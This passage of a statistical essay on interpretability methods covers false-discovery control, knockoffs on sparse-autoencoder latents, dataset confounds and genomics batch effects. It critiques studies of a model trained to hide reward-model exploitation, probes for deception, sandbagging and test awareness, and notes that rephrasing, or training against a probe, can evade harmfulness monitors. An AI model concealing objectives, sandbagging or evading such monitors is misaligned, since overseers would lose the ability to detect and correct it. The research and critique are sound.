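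How much resampling gains over Bonferroni depends on the data. Carlson used a related method, which gives each text a random weight instead of a random label, on a survey experiment about inflation. Some respondents read an explanation that blamed pent-up demand, and the next day all respondents explained inflation in their own words. For 758 answers and 5,420 latents, Bonferroni found 97 differences and resampling found 106. Tolerating up to four false discoveries raised the number to 162. In a second experiment with weaker effects, Bonferroni and resampling both found three differences, and tolerating up to four false discoveries raised the number to 17. At least in these data, the number of differences found depended much more on how many false discoveries were tolerated than on how correlation was handled.

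Shuffling the labels is also an easy way to check the whole procedure. Carlson recommends assigning placebo labels at random, running the screen and counting the discoveries, all of which must be false. If a method is supposed to return no more than four false discoveries and returns 40, something is wrong with it. The check works for any screen, including one that ranks latents by an improvised score with no known distribution.

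### Tests that nobody counts

The corrections so far assume that the researcher knows how many tests there were. But someone looking for refusal latents may try four layers, three token positions, three pooling rules and two SAEs, and report only the combination with the clearest results. That makes 72 screens of 65,536 latents each, or 4.7 million tests, and a Bonferroni correction for the one reported screen doesn't account for the other 71. If the 72 screens were independent and contained only null latents, the chance that at least one would yield a "significant" latent would be $1 - 0.95^{72}$, or 97.5%. The real figure is lower because the screens use the same texts and so are not independent, but it could still be far above 5%.

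The count should include analyses that the researcher would have run if the first ones had failed. Researchers rarely record these, and leaving them out may not be dishonest. Someone who sees nothing at layer 12 and moves on to layer 20 is doing ordinary exploration.

One valid way to handle this is to count every combination in the correction, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.00000001. A permutation test can be less conservative and still account for every combination if each shuffle repeats the entire search, including the choice of the best layer and pooling rule. One can also fix the choices in advance, or explore on half the prompts and test on the other half. Guo and colleagues split their prompts in their study of latent ablations. They applied Benjamini-Hochberg within each task to 7,063 prompts and used a separate 1,755 to measure what the selected latents did. Using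 separate prompts also guards against the inflated effects that selection produces.

Carlson argues that picking an SAE to get a desired result is unlikely to work, because different SAEs tend to learn similar latents. That may be right for a prominent concept that every SAE captures, but it seems less reassuring for a chance finding, which requires only one latent in one SAE to correlate with the labels.

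### Knockoffs

The tests above examine one latent at a time, so a latent can pass only because it fires alongside another that is informative about the label. Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues introduced, use a stricter criterion. A latent counts as null if it carries no information about the label once the values of all the other latents are known. The method then creates a synthetic copy of each latent and compares the latent with its copy.

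1. For each latent $X_j$, generate a knockoff $\tilde X_j$ without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all latents and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff thus has the same correlations with the other latents as its original does.
2. Fit a single model that predicts the label from the latents and the knockoffs together, and take the sizes of the coefficients, $|\beta_j|$ and $|\tilde\beta_j|$, as measures of importance.
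3. Compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$. A large positive value means that the latent beat its twin.
4. Choose the smallest threshold $t > 0$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

5. Select every latent with $W_j \ge t$.

The fourth step works because a null latent and its knockoff are equally likely to come out as the more important of the two in the model, so the sign of the latent's $W_j$ is a fair coin flip. About as many null latents should therefore score below $-t$ as above $t$. The researcher can't see which of the high scorers are null, but the number of low scorers estimates how many are. If 60 latents score above 0.2 and five score below −0.2, the ratio is $(1 + 5)/60 = 0.1$, and all 60 qualify at a target FDR of 10%. The method doesn't require p-values or assume any form for the relation between latents and label, and its guarantee holds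 for any sample size.

In return, the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the latents. This requirement is often reasonable in genetics, since geneticists have good models of how variants occur together and large collections of genomes to fit those models to.

### Knockoffs applied to a sparse autoencoder

Enkhbayar was the first to use knockoffs on SAE latents. He used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and the task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences, out of 32,768 in a layer 3 SAE, and built a knockoff for each. At a target FDR of 0.1, the procedure selected 129 latents, all with $W_j$ of at least 0.158.

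Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents he examined carry information about sentiment, that the other 75% are noise or spurious, and that at most 10% of the 129 are false. The first difficulty is with the 10% guarantee. He writes that the method doesn't assume normality, but he generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the latents. SAE latents are far from normal, since they are never negative and are often exactly zero. His third-ranked latent, for example, fires on 5% of the sentences.

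*Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) proves that the FDR can exceed its target by an amount that grows with the error in each feature's estimated distribution given the others. It also cites cases in which matching only means and covariances failed to control the FDR because the features had heavy tails (rare, very large values). A latent that is usually zero and occasionally large has such tails. If a null latent fires on exactly the same words as a relevant one, its normal twin reproduces the correlation but not the exact coincidence, so the original may win more than half the time. The paper's bounds describe the worst case, and the true error rate here may be acceptable, but nobody has shown this.

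Interpretability researchers could do much better than this. Knockoffs work best when there is enough unlabeled data to learn how the variables are distributed, and researchers can run a model on millions of unlabeled texts to learn how its latents are distributed. They could also create artificial labels that depend on a few known latents, run the procedure, and count how many other latents it selects.

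The claim that 75% of the latents are noise doesn't follow either. Failing to select a latent is not evidence that it is null, particularly with this version of the method. Enkhbayar used "equicorrelated" knockoffs, and Candès and colleagues warn that with many correlated features these become nearly identical to the originals. The model then can't separate a relevant latent from its knockoff. Of the 512 statistics Enkhbayar computed, 180 were not positive. If a null latent's statistic is equally likely to be positive or negative, at most about 360 of the latents, or 70%, are null, and fewer if some of the 180 belong to relevant latents. The test did not include the other 32,256 latents in the dictionary.

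Null latents produce negative statistics half the time, and the method relies on these values to estimate its errors. Chance is enough to explain even the lowest value, −0.445, though he also suggests that the latents with the most negative statistics encode misleading patterns that a simpler method would have selected.

The gap in $W_j$ between the selected latents and the rest is partly a result of selecting the latents with the highest values. The average $W_j$ was 0.363 for the selected latents and 0.011 for the rest, which he reports as a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79. Comparing the top quarter of random draws from a normal distribution with the rest gives a $d$ of about 2.7 by the same formula. His ratio of 5.4 between the selected latents and the typical size of the others is better evidence, since the random numbers would give about 2, but that benchmark also depends on the shape of the distribution.

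A classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is equally hard to interpret. The paper attributes this figure in one place to a classifier that used only the selected latents and in another to one that used all 512 latents and their knockoffs. Both describe accuracy on the training sentences. Which classifier it was matters a great deal, because an unpenalized linear fit to pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 random labels right with 1,024 columns and 57% with 129.

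The scores are good evidence that many of these latents carry information about sentiment, though he doesn't emphasize this. A threshold of 0.158 means that at most 11 latents scored below −0.158, while 129 scored above 0.158. Coin flips would almost never produce such an imbalance.

### A screen for concealment

An independent researcher's screen illustrates these issues with a behavior that matters for safety. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic released the model along with 3,573 pairs of responses. In each pair, the responses answer the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other confesses it.

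The researcher ran each response through the model without its prompt, averaged the activations at layer 50 over the tokens, and passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 latents. The researcher then compared concealing and confessing responses with a t-test for each latent. Forty-three latents passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00000076, and all of them were more active during concealment. The effect disappeared when the researcher used the whole conversation instead of the response alone.

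The first of two controls repeated the analysis on about 57,000 examples from a different dataset, which contrasts responses that exploit the reward model with responses that don't. The concealment latents showed no difference there, with p-values above 0.5. This counts against the idea that the latents respond to any contrast between good and bad behavior in this family of datasets. The result is also slightly suspicious, because latents with no real difference should have p-values below 0.5 half the time, so it would be odd if all 43 were above it.

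The second control ran the same responses through the original Llama model, which had not received the deceptive training. The table gives the difference in average activation between concealing and confessing responses.

| Latent | Deceptive model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

This is the more informative control. The original model has no hidden objective, so any difference it shows must come from the wording of the responses. Wording can account for half the difference in latent 53054 and more than all of it in latent 57634, which had not passed the Bonferroni threshold. Latent 33404 looks like a product of the training, but that conclusion is tentative because the SAE learned its dictionary from the original model and may describe the retrained one less well.

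The write-up describes paired t-tests, but the posted code runs unpaired ones. This probably didn't create the finding, since ignoring the pairing usually makes p-values too large. Also, one of the five latents listed as passing the Bonferroni threshold has a p-value of 0.00000447, about six times that threshold, so either the list or the number is wrong.

Only 54 latents had p-values below 0.001, fewer than the roughly 66 expected by chance if all 65,536 had been testable and null. Most latents were probably zero on every averaged response and so had no p-value. In that case, the researcher ran far fewer tests than the Bonferroni correction assumed, and the correction was stricter than it needed to be.

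So chance is a poor explanation for the strongest latents, unless the 3,573 prompts are much less varied than their number suggests. Latent 6725 fires on boilerplate in which the model describes itself as an AI language model designed to help, and latent 53054 fires on praise for the user's question. Evasive answers often contain such phrases, but honest answers can contain them too. The differences in activation between concealing and confessing responses are also small. If the posted code produced the p-values, latent 6725, with a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-30}$, has a Cohen's $d$ of only 0.27. For roughly normal activations that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, so on its own the latent would be nearly useless for telling the two kinds of response apart.

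### Differences that survive any correction

Every method in this section tests whether random labels could have produced the observed difference, so none stops trivial differences from passing when the dataset is large. With about 20,000 texts on each side, a difference of $d = 0.05$, which gives an AUROC of only 0.51, has an even chance of passing a Bonferroni correction for 65,536 latents. Researchers can exclude such differences by setting a minimum size in advance and reporting the size of each difference next to its p-value.

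Confounds are harder to rule out than chance differences, since they can be large. If the refused requests are mostly about weapons, a weapons latent will pass every test described here. Shuffling the labels doesn't help, because it breaks every link to the label, including the link to the topic. In the inflation experiment, Carlson could attribute the differences to the explanation because readers were randomly assigned to explanations. Refusals aren't randomly assigned to requests, because whether the model refuses depends on what the request contains.

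## When the two datasets differ in more than the behavior

Suppose that a feature's activation on a text depends on the behavior and on one incidental property, such as whether the text is about weapons:

$$\text{activation} = a + bB + cC + \text{noise}$$

$B$ is 1 if the text shows the behavior and 0 if not, and $C$ is 1 if the text has the incidental property and 0 if not. If a share $p_1$ of the texts with the behavior have the property, their average activation is $a + b + cp_1$. If a share $p_0$ of the other texts have it, their average is $a + cp_0$. The contrast therefore returns

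$$b + c(p_1 - p_0)$$

The researcher wants $b$. The other term is zero only if the feature does not depend on the property ($c = 0$) or if the property is equally common in both sets ($p_1 = p_0$). Batch effects in genomics have the same form, with $C$ as the day the laboratory processed a sample.

Suppose a weapons feature has $c = 0.5$ and nothing to do with refusal, so $b = 0$. If 90% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones are about weapons, the difference is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. With noise of standard deviation 1 and 1,000 prompts on each side, the t-value is about 8.8 and the p-value about $10^{-18}$.

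More data makes this worse, because the estimate settles on 0.4 instead of zero as the sample grows. With 10,000 prompts in each dataset, the t-value is 28. In a large enough sample, even a slight imbalance, such as weapons coming up in 55% of refused requests and 45% of answered ones, becomes statistically significant.

A confound can also hide a real association. A feature with $b = 0.4$ and $c = -0.5$ would show no difference in the 90/10 example.

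Real texts have many incidental properties, and each adds its own term to the difference. A large dictionary probably has latents for most of these properties, so those latents can easily fill the top of the ranking.

A researcher who has recorded $C$ can correct for it if some texts break the pattern. In the 90/10 example, 100 refused requests are not about weapons and 100 answered requests are about weapons. Comparing refused with answered requests within each topic and averaging the two results gives an unbiased estimate of $b$, but makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large. A 99/1 split makes it five times as large, so the same precision takes 25 times as many prompts. With a 100/0 split, the contrast gives $b + c$, and no analysis can distinguish a feature with $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0$ from one with $b = 0$ and $c = 0.4$, because they produce exactly the same data. The researcher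 then needs new texts in which the behavior and the property do not always occur together, which a crossed design provides.

### The usual incidental differences

Ideally, the two sets of inputs differ only in the feature of interest (*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, 2025), but most datasets fall well short of this.

*CG-Probes* (2026) describes probes that grade patients' questions. A probe could infer the grade from the topic, because questions about liver metastases are easy to tell apart from questions about parking. The researchers therefore paired each question with a higher-grade one on the same topic.

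**Length.** *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) first contrasted reasoning with factual recall by comparing competition math problems with trivia questions. The math problems are systematically longer, so a classifier could tell the two datasets apart by length. Pairing each problem with a question of nearly the same length left only 20 examples, far too few for a probe with 1,024 inputs. The paper then added two more datasets and matched the overall length distributions instead.

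**System prompt or instruction.** If a researcher tells the model to lie in one dataset and to be honest in the other, the contrast will find latents for the instructions as well as for lying. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same math questions with two instructions, one asking for a direct answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning. This keeps the topic fixed, but the researchers caution that the average difference in activations still mixes reasoning with formatting, wordiness and other effects of the prompt.

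**Template and format.** If one dataset consists of chats and the other of plain documents, every latent for chat formatting markers will differ. Answer templates can also affect probe results. The forum post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different* describes probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Putting the responses into a fixed answer template raised the AUROC by 0.207 for a probe that averaged over the whole response and lowered it by 0.192 for one that averaged over the last four tokens.

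A larger test of format concerns "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Researchers usually train probes for this on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after matching the lengths of the two sets. The probe flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chat messages. But it also flagged 94.5% of ordinary requests that another model had rewritten in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect.

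When Devbunova retrained the probe on data in which format no longer predicted the label, it flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) takes this to mean that the probe recovered a genuine signal about context. The result may not support that interpretation, because the new training data still had confounds. One model had written all the benchmark-style requests, and all the conversational test items came from a single dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognize these sources.

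**Style.** In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions with over 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. A simple classifier based on word counts was 84% to 100% accurate on the original data, so the probes could have done well without any representation of harm. Some of the improvement after paraphrasing may be due to authorship, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and an earlier OpenAI model wrote the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset used for training.

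The two datasets may differ in whether a person or a model wrote them. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four models summarize BBC news articles in one or two sentences. A linear classifier on each model's average activations separated its own summaries from human-written ones with an AUROC of at least 0.986. Classifiers can also use activations from a model that wrote none of the text. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, used the activations of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small older model, to separate human writing from text by GPT-3.5, Claude, PaLM-2 and Llama-2. The AUROC was at least 0.998 when the training and test texts came from the same source. So if a researcher takes honest statements from an encyclopedia and has a model write the deceptive ones, a classifier could separate the two datasets almost perfectly by authorship alone.

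The two datasets may differ in whether the model wrote the text. A model can usually predict its own text better than human text. When Ardoin and colleagues included the prompt, predictability alone separated a model's summaries from human ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Without the prompt, predictability did not separate them, but the activations still did. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports an activation direction for this distinction. Adding it to the activations made the model claim to have written any text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written it.

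Differences other than the behavior matter most when the behavior isn't evident in the text. Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* summarizes a comparison of probes trained on a model's own responses with probes trained on responses from other sources. Probes for behaviors evident in the text were robust, while those for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging were very sensitive to a change of domain.

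Potential confounds don't always cause trouble. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) varied the language, length, tone and prompt style of its synthetic data. The researchers trained probes on one variety and tested them on the others, and none of the four properties significantly affected accuracy.

### Testing supposed reasoning features

These examples mostly concern probes, but Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested what a screen of SAE latents selects. They contrasted two collections of written-out reasoning with general web text and took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$. They repeated this in 22 configurations that varied the model, layer, reasoning dataset and, in two cases, the ranking score. In the 14 main configurations, the top 100 latents had an average $d$ between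 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text.

The team suspected that many of the latents respond to words that often accompany reasoning, such as "wait" or "therefore". To test this, they found the tokens on which each candidate latent was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into web text, a method called token injection. In the simplest version, they put three of these tokens at the start of a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens or short phrases. For each, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, and they kept the largest effect of the eight.

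In the main configurations, injection activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. With the other eight configurations included, the range is 43% to 96%. A candidate counted as activated if $d$ was at least 0.2, a low threshold that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56 for roughly normal activations. But between 23% and 66% of the candidates in the main configurations had a $d$ of at least 0.8, a large effect for three words of web text.

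The size of the activations gives a more mixed picture. The table shows the results for one layer of Gemma-3-12B, averaged over the candidates.

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 417 | 26 |
| Web text with injected tokens | 550 | 69 |
| Reasoning text | 558 | 144 |

Injecting a few tokens closed 94% of the gap in mean activation but only 36% of the gap in median activation. A few very large activations probably dominate the mean, so the injected tokens reproduce the activation seen on reasoning for some candidate features but not for others. None of the eight strategies inserted random tokens for comparison, so part of the increase could also come from disrupting the passage.

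For candidates that did not respond to injection, Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples, examining up to 20 candidates per configuration. Gemini proposed what pattern the latent might detect, then wrote passages that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning texts that most activated the latent. A passage without reasoning counted against the latent if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted against it if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round.

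Gemini examined 248 candidates in the main configurations and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. One candidate, for example, was active both on text that splits a multiplication into steps and on instructions for packing china plate by plate.

The paraphrase test is weaker evidence than the token injection. Many of the paraphrases seem to have lost the reasoning along with the wording. One text worked out how to multiply 63 by 400, and its paraphrase says only that patterns such as powers of ten make large multiplications simpler. A real reasoning latent should be inactive on that paraphrase. The study also had no latent that should have passed the test, so it's hard to know whether the candidates were bad or the test was too strict.

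The steering study tested only three latents in one model, adding a vector scaled to twice each latent's maximum activation. The paper describes the result as minimal changes or degradations. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% for one latent, 20.2% for another and 33.3% for the third. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so steering with the first two latents probably disrupted the model's answers altogether, and those results are weak evidence for or against the latents having a role in reasoning.

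The contrast was also heavily confounded, because mathematical reasoning and random web pages differ in topic, format, style and author. In the Gemma-3 models, the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents, as one would expect if many of the latents depended on properties of a particular dataset. The study is good evidence that this kind of screen mostly finds cues, though a closely matched contrast might do better.

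### Why a sparse dictionary might prefer cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might represent a cue more readily than the behavior it accompanies. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = \alpha v_1 + \beta g$$

The fixed direction $v_1$ represents the cue, and the random vector $g$ represents everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text. The average squared length of $g$ is 1, spread evenly over $k - 1$ other directions.

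They then give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one decoder direction for the cue and one for each of the others, all at right angles. The activations $z_i$ of the latents minimize

$$\Big\|h - \sum_i z_i v_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each latent can be solved separately. The penalty shrinks its value by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue has all its strength in one latent, so it loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied part has a typical strength of only $\beta/\sqrt{k-1}$ per latent, and when $k$ is large, nearly all of these values fall below the threshold. The theorem says that the expected squared size of what survives is at most

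$$\beta^2 \cdot \frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2\beta}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. This bound falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. For example, let $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so that the cue and the varied part start out equally strong and the threshold is 0.25. The exact shares of squared size that survive are as follows.

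| Directions in the varied part | Typical strength in each | Varied part kept | Cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% | 56% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 8.5% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.24% | 56% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of using a penalty.

The mathematics is correct, but the setting assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It assumes that the varied part averages to zero, so reasoning has no stable direction. A plain difference of means would then find only the cue, even without an SAE. If reasoning did have a stable direction, the SAE would keep it just as well as it keeps the cue.

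The result also depends on the even spread. Suppose each text used only four of the 100 directions, at a strength of 0.5 each. The total strength would be the same, but all four values would exceed the threshold, and the SAE would have separate latents for many kinds of reasoning. Researchers use SAEs in the hope that activations look like this. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem as motivation for their experiments and note that it leaves out how SAEs learn their dictionaries.

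### When a cue is part of the behavior

However, a cue may be part of how the model carries out the behavior. A language model's output becomes part of its input, so generating "wait" can lead it to check its previous step. Ma and colleagues accept that words can be part of reasoning, and object only to treating a latent for such a word as a representation of the reasoning.

The reply holds if changing the feature changes the behavior, which contrasting datasets cannot show. Evidence from steering comes from He and colleagues, who took the latents that differed most between their two instructions, steered with each on training questions, and kept those that helped. In Gemma-3-12B, which Ma and colleagues also studied, steering one latent at the first generated token raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 18.2% to 70.9%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 92.7%. Steering also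 lengthened the average response from 5 tokens to 101, so the latent probably helps by getting the model to write out its working.

Length alone doesn't explain the results, though. When the team suppressed 25 such latents in Qwen3-4B while asking it for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, even though the responses became slightly longer.

They also checked whether the latent tracks the vocabulary of reasoning. They told Llama-3.1-8B to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", without calculating anything. The latent was less active than when the model gave a direct answer, which is evidence against it tracking those words. The test doesn't rule out that the latent tracks instructions to work something out, because the prompt forbade calculation.

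These results don't contradict the failed steering by Ma and colleagues, because the study by He and colleagues used a better-matched contrast, selected latents by their effect on accuracy, and tuned the strength of the intervention. A useful further test would steer with a supposed cue latent while preventing the model from writing the cue. If the benefit disappeared, that would mean it depends on the model writing the cue.

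### When a cue is enough for monitoring

Another reply is that a monitor can work without detecting the behavior itself. If 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones contain a cue, a perfect cue detector catches 90% of the harmful requests with a 10% false alarm rate, even if $b = 0$.

This works as long as $p_1$ and $p_0$ stay about the same in deployment. The high-stakes probes are an encouraging case. The abstract on a workshop page titled *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports that these probes achieved a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real-world data unlike their synthetic training data. For a monitor, this result is more useful evidence than a good explanation of what the probes detect.

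Wang and colleagues trained a harmfulness probe on Llama-3.1-70B using one collection of harmful questions. It scored 99.4% on held-out data from the same sources but caught only 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, even though nobody had tried to evade it. An attacker who knows which cue the probe relies on can rephrase a request to avoid it, and a developer who trains a model against the probe may teach the model to drop the cue and keep the behavior.

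## What genomics learned from batch effects

Geneticists ran into confounded datasets long before interpretability researchers did. In several prominent studies, a laboratory processed the two groups of samples at different times, and critics argued that the timing could explain the reported differences. Statisticians have since developed ways to correct for such batch effects. Some of these would also work on prompts, but none can help when each batch contains samples from only one group.

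### Gene expression in two populations

In 2007, Spielman, Cheung and colleagues compared gene expression in cell lines from people of European ancestry and people of Chinese or Japanese ancestry. Expression differed significantly between the two groups for 1,097 of 4,197 genes (26%), after correction for the number of tests.

Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, reanalyzed Spielman's data. They estimated the share of genes with no difference in expression from the whole histogram of p-values, as Storey and Tibshirani had done for breast tumors, and concluded that at least 78% of the genes differed between the Europeans and Asians. They found this implausible because they had recently estimated that only about 17% of genes differ between people of European and Yoruba (West African) ancestry. The smaller size of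 that earlier study explained only part of the gap, since random samples of eight Europeans and eight Asians from Spielman's data still gave an average of 43%.

Akey and colleagues found a likely cause in the data file headers, which give the date of each measurement. The laboratory had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004 and all of the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006. The team then repeated the estimate for other comparisons.

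| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian samples | 78% |
| Processing years, all samples | 94% |
| European and Asian samples, adjusting for year | 0% |
| Processing years, European samples only | 79% |

The last row is the most damaging because it compares only European samples, where ancestry can't explain the differences, yet about as many genes differed between processing years as between populations. The 0% is much weaker evidence, because year and population nearly coincide and adjusting for one removes almost any effect of the other, real or not. Akey and colleagues therefore concluded only that the differences can't be attributed to biology from these data, not that the populations were the same.

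Spielman and Cheung replied in the same issue. Their paper had described the processing as randomized by population, and they conceded that "this was not actually done". They said they had not meant to mislead anyone, because the Asian cell lines had shared a batch with other cell lines from the same collection as the European ones. But they defended their results, citing a study by another group that they said confirmed their findings and a part of their own paper that the critics had not reanalyzed. They had reported there that, for the genes with the strongest evidence of control by a nearby genetic variant, differences in how common the variant was largely explained the differences in expression.

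This argument is good because the year a laboratory measures a sample can't change the donor's DNA. Akey and colleagues had warned that a variant whose frequency differs between batches will correlate with anything else that differs between them. This is a problem for associations found by pooling the two populations, but it matters much less if the variant also predicts expression within a single population. So some of the reported differences were probably real, though comparing averages can't show which ones.

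### Batch effects in other datasets

In 2010, statisticians examined nine public datasets, including measurements of gene expression, proteins and DNA. They tested whether each measurement was associated with the date a laboratory processed the sample or the group it was processed in. The share of measurements with such an association ranged from 32.1% to 99.5% across the datasets.

The group had chosen three of the nine because earlier papers had reported batch effects in them. Some of the associations could also be biological, since date and outcome partly overlapped in several datasets. But in data from a bipolar disorder study, where the overlap was slight, the share was still 83.8%.

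Laboratories routinely normalize their data by rescaling each sample so that its overall distribution matches those of the others. This doesn't remove batch effects, because they can raise the measurements for one gene and lower them for another. In a bladder cancer dataset, the healthy samples still clustered perfectly by processing date after normalization.

The date is often only a proxy for unrecorded causes, such as reagent quality or laboratory temperature. In one set of DNA sequencing data, 32% of the measurements were associated with the date, but up to 73% were associated with one of the largest patterns of variation. Biology is unlikely to explain that pattern, since only 17% were associated with the biological outcome.

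One of the nine datasets came from a 2002 study that used proteins in blood serum to detect ovarian cancer. Processing group and diagnosis coincided completely, so the 51.7% of measurements associated with the diagnosis were also associated with the processing group. A follow-up study seemed to confirm the results, which then led to a diagnostic test. The test was already on offer when the US Food and Drug Administration blocked it until further validation because other scientists had objected.

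### Human and mouse tissues

In 2014, the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a large project to catalog the working parts of the mouse genome, reported that gene expression depends more on species than on tissue. For example, Madhusoodanan writes in *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* that gene expression in a mouse heart was closer to that in a mouse liver than to that in a human heart. The result contradicted most earlier work and cast doubt on the mouse as a model for human disease.

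In *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015) used identifiers in the raw files to work out how the laboratory had sequenced the 26 samples, one from each of 13 tissues in each species. Only one of the five sequencing batches contained both species. After a standard batch correction, the samples clustered mostly by tissue. The five largest patterns in the corrected data, which together accounted for 56% of the variation, no longer separated the species, but the sixth, which accounted for 6%, still did.

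Gilad and Mizrahi-Man call the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong", and they don't claim to have proved that tissue matters more than species. They note that correcting for batch also removed most of the effect of species. Two reviewers of their paper pointed out that if batch and species almost coincide, a correction for batch has to remove the species difference whether or not it is real. Gilad agreed in his reply that correcting this dataset was futile.

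The consortium's researchers then sequenced the samples again with a better design and reported that the species still differed. According to the blog post *mouse human transcriptomics and batch effects*, the new plot looks much like the original, although the tissues also line up across species along some of its axes. This answers the objection about sequencing batches, but sequencing the same samples again can't remove other differences between them. The human and mouse tissue may have been extracted and prepared differently, and one reviewer noted that the samples differed in the sex of the donors.

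Similarly, rerunning the same prompts through a model can correct a mistake in how the researcher recorded the activations. But if one source supplied all the refused requests and another supplied all the answered ones, the new activations will have the same confound as the old ones.

### Ways to correct for batches

The most reliable remedy is to balance the batches before the experiment begins. The laboratory records the date, technician and reagents for every sample and puts equal proportions of patients and controls into every batch. A batch effect then shifts both groups equally, so it adds noise without biasing the comparison.

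If the batches are unequal, a researcher can include them in the statistical model. For gene $g$ in sample $j$ of batch $i$, the model is

$$Y_{ijg} = \alpha_g + \beta_g X_{ij} + \gamma_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

$X_{ij}$ is 1 for a patient and 0 for a control, $\beta_g$ is the difference the researcher wants, and $\gamma_{ig}$ is the shift that batch $i$ causes in gene $g$. Fitting the model amounts to comparing patients with controls inside each batch and averaging the results. A batch with $n_{iA}$ patients and $n_{iB}$ controls gets the weight

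$$\nu_i = \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}$$

A batch of 50 patients and 50 controls has a weight of 25, while one of 99 patients and one control has a weight of 0.99. A batch that contains only patients has zero weight. If every batch contains only one group, the total weight is zero and there is no estimate.

Researchers often prefer to clean the data once and reuse them in many analyses. The most common tool for this is ComBat. *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies* (Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. ComBat lets a batch change the spread of a gene's values as well as their average, so the noise term becomes $\delta_{ig}\varepsilon_{ijg}$. ComBat has four steps.

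1. For each gene, subtract the overall average and the estimated group difference, and divide by the gene's standard deviation.
2. In each batch, estimate the average and the spread of what remains.
3. Pull each gene's estimates toward the average for all genes in that batch. Five samples say little about how a batch affects one gene, but thousands of genes together show how strong its effects tend to be.
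4. Subtract the estimated shift, divide by the estimated spread, and restore the overall average and the group difference.

One drawback is that adding a new batch changes the corrected values of the old batches, so a diagnostic test developed on the earlier values may no longer fit. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a version that leaves one reference batch unchanged and adjusts all the others to match it.

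These methods require the researcher to know the batches. Surrogate variable analysis is for cases where nobody recorded them. Roughly, it subtracts what the group label explains from each gene's expression level and looks for patterns that many genes still share. It then adds those patterns to the model as if they were recorded batches. This can work because a change of temperature or reagent usually affects hundreds of genes.

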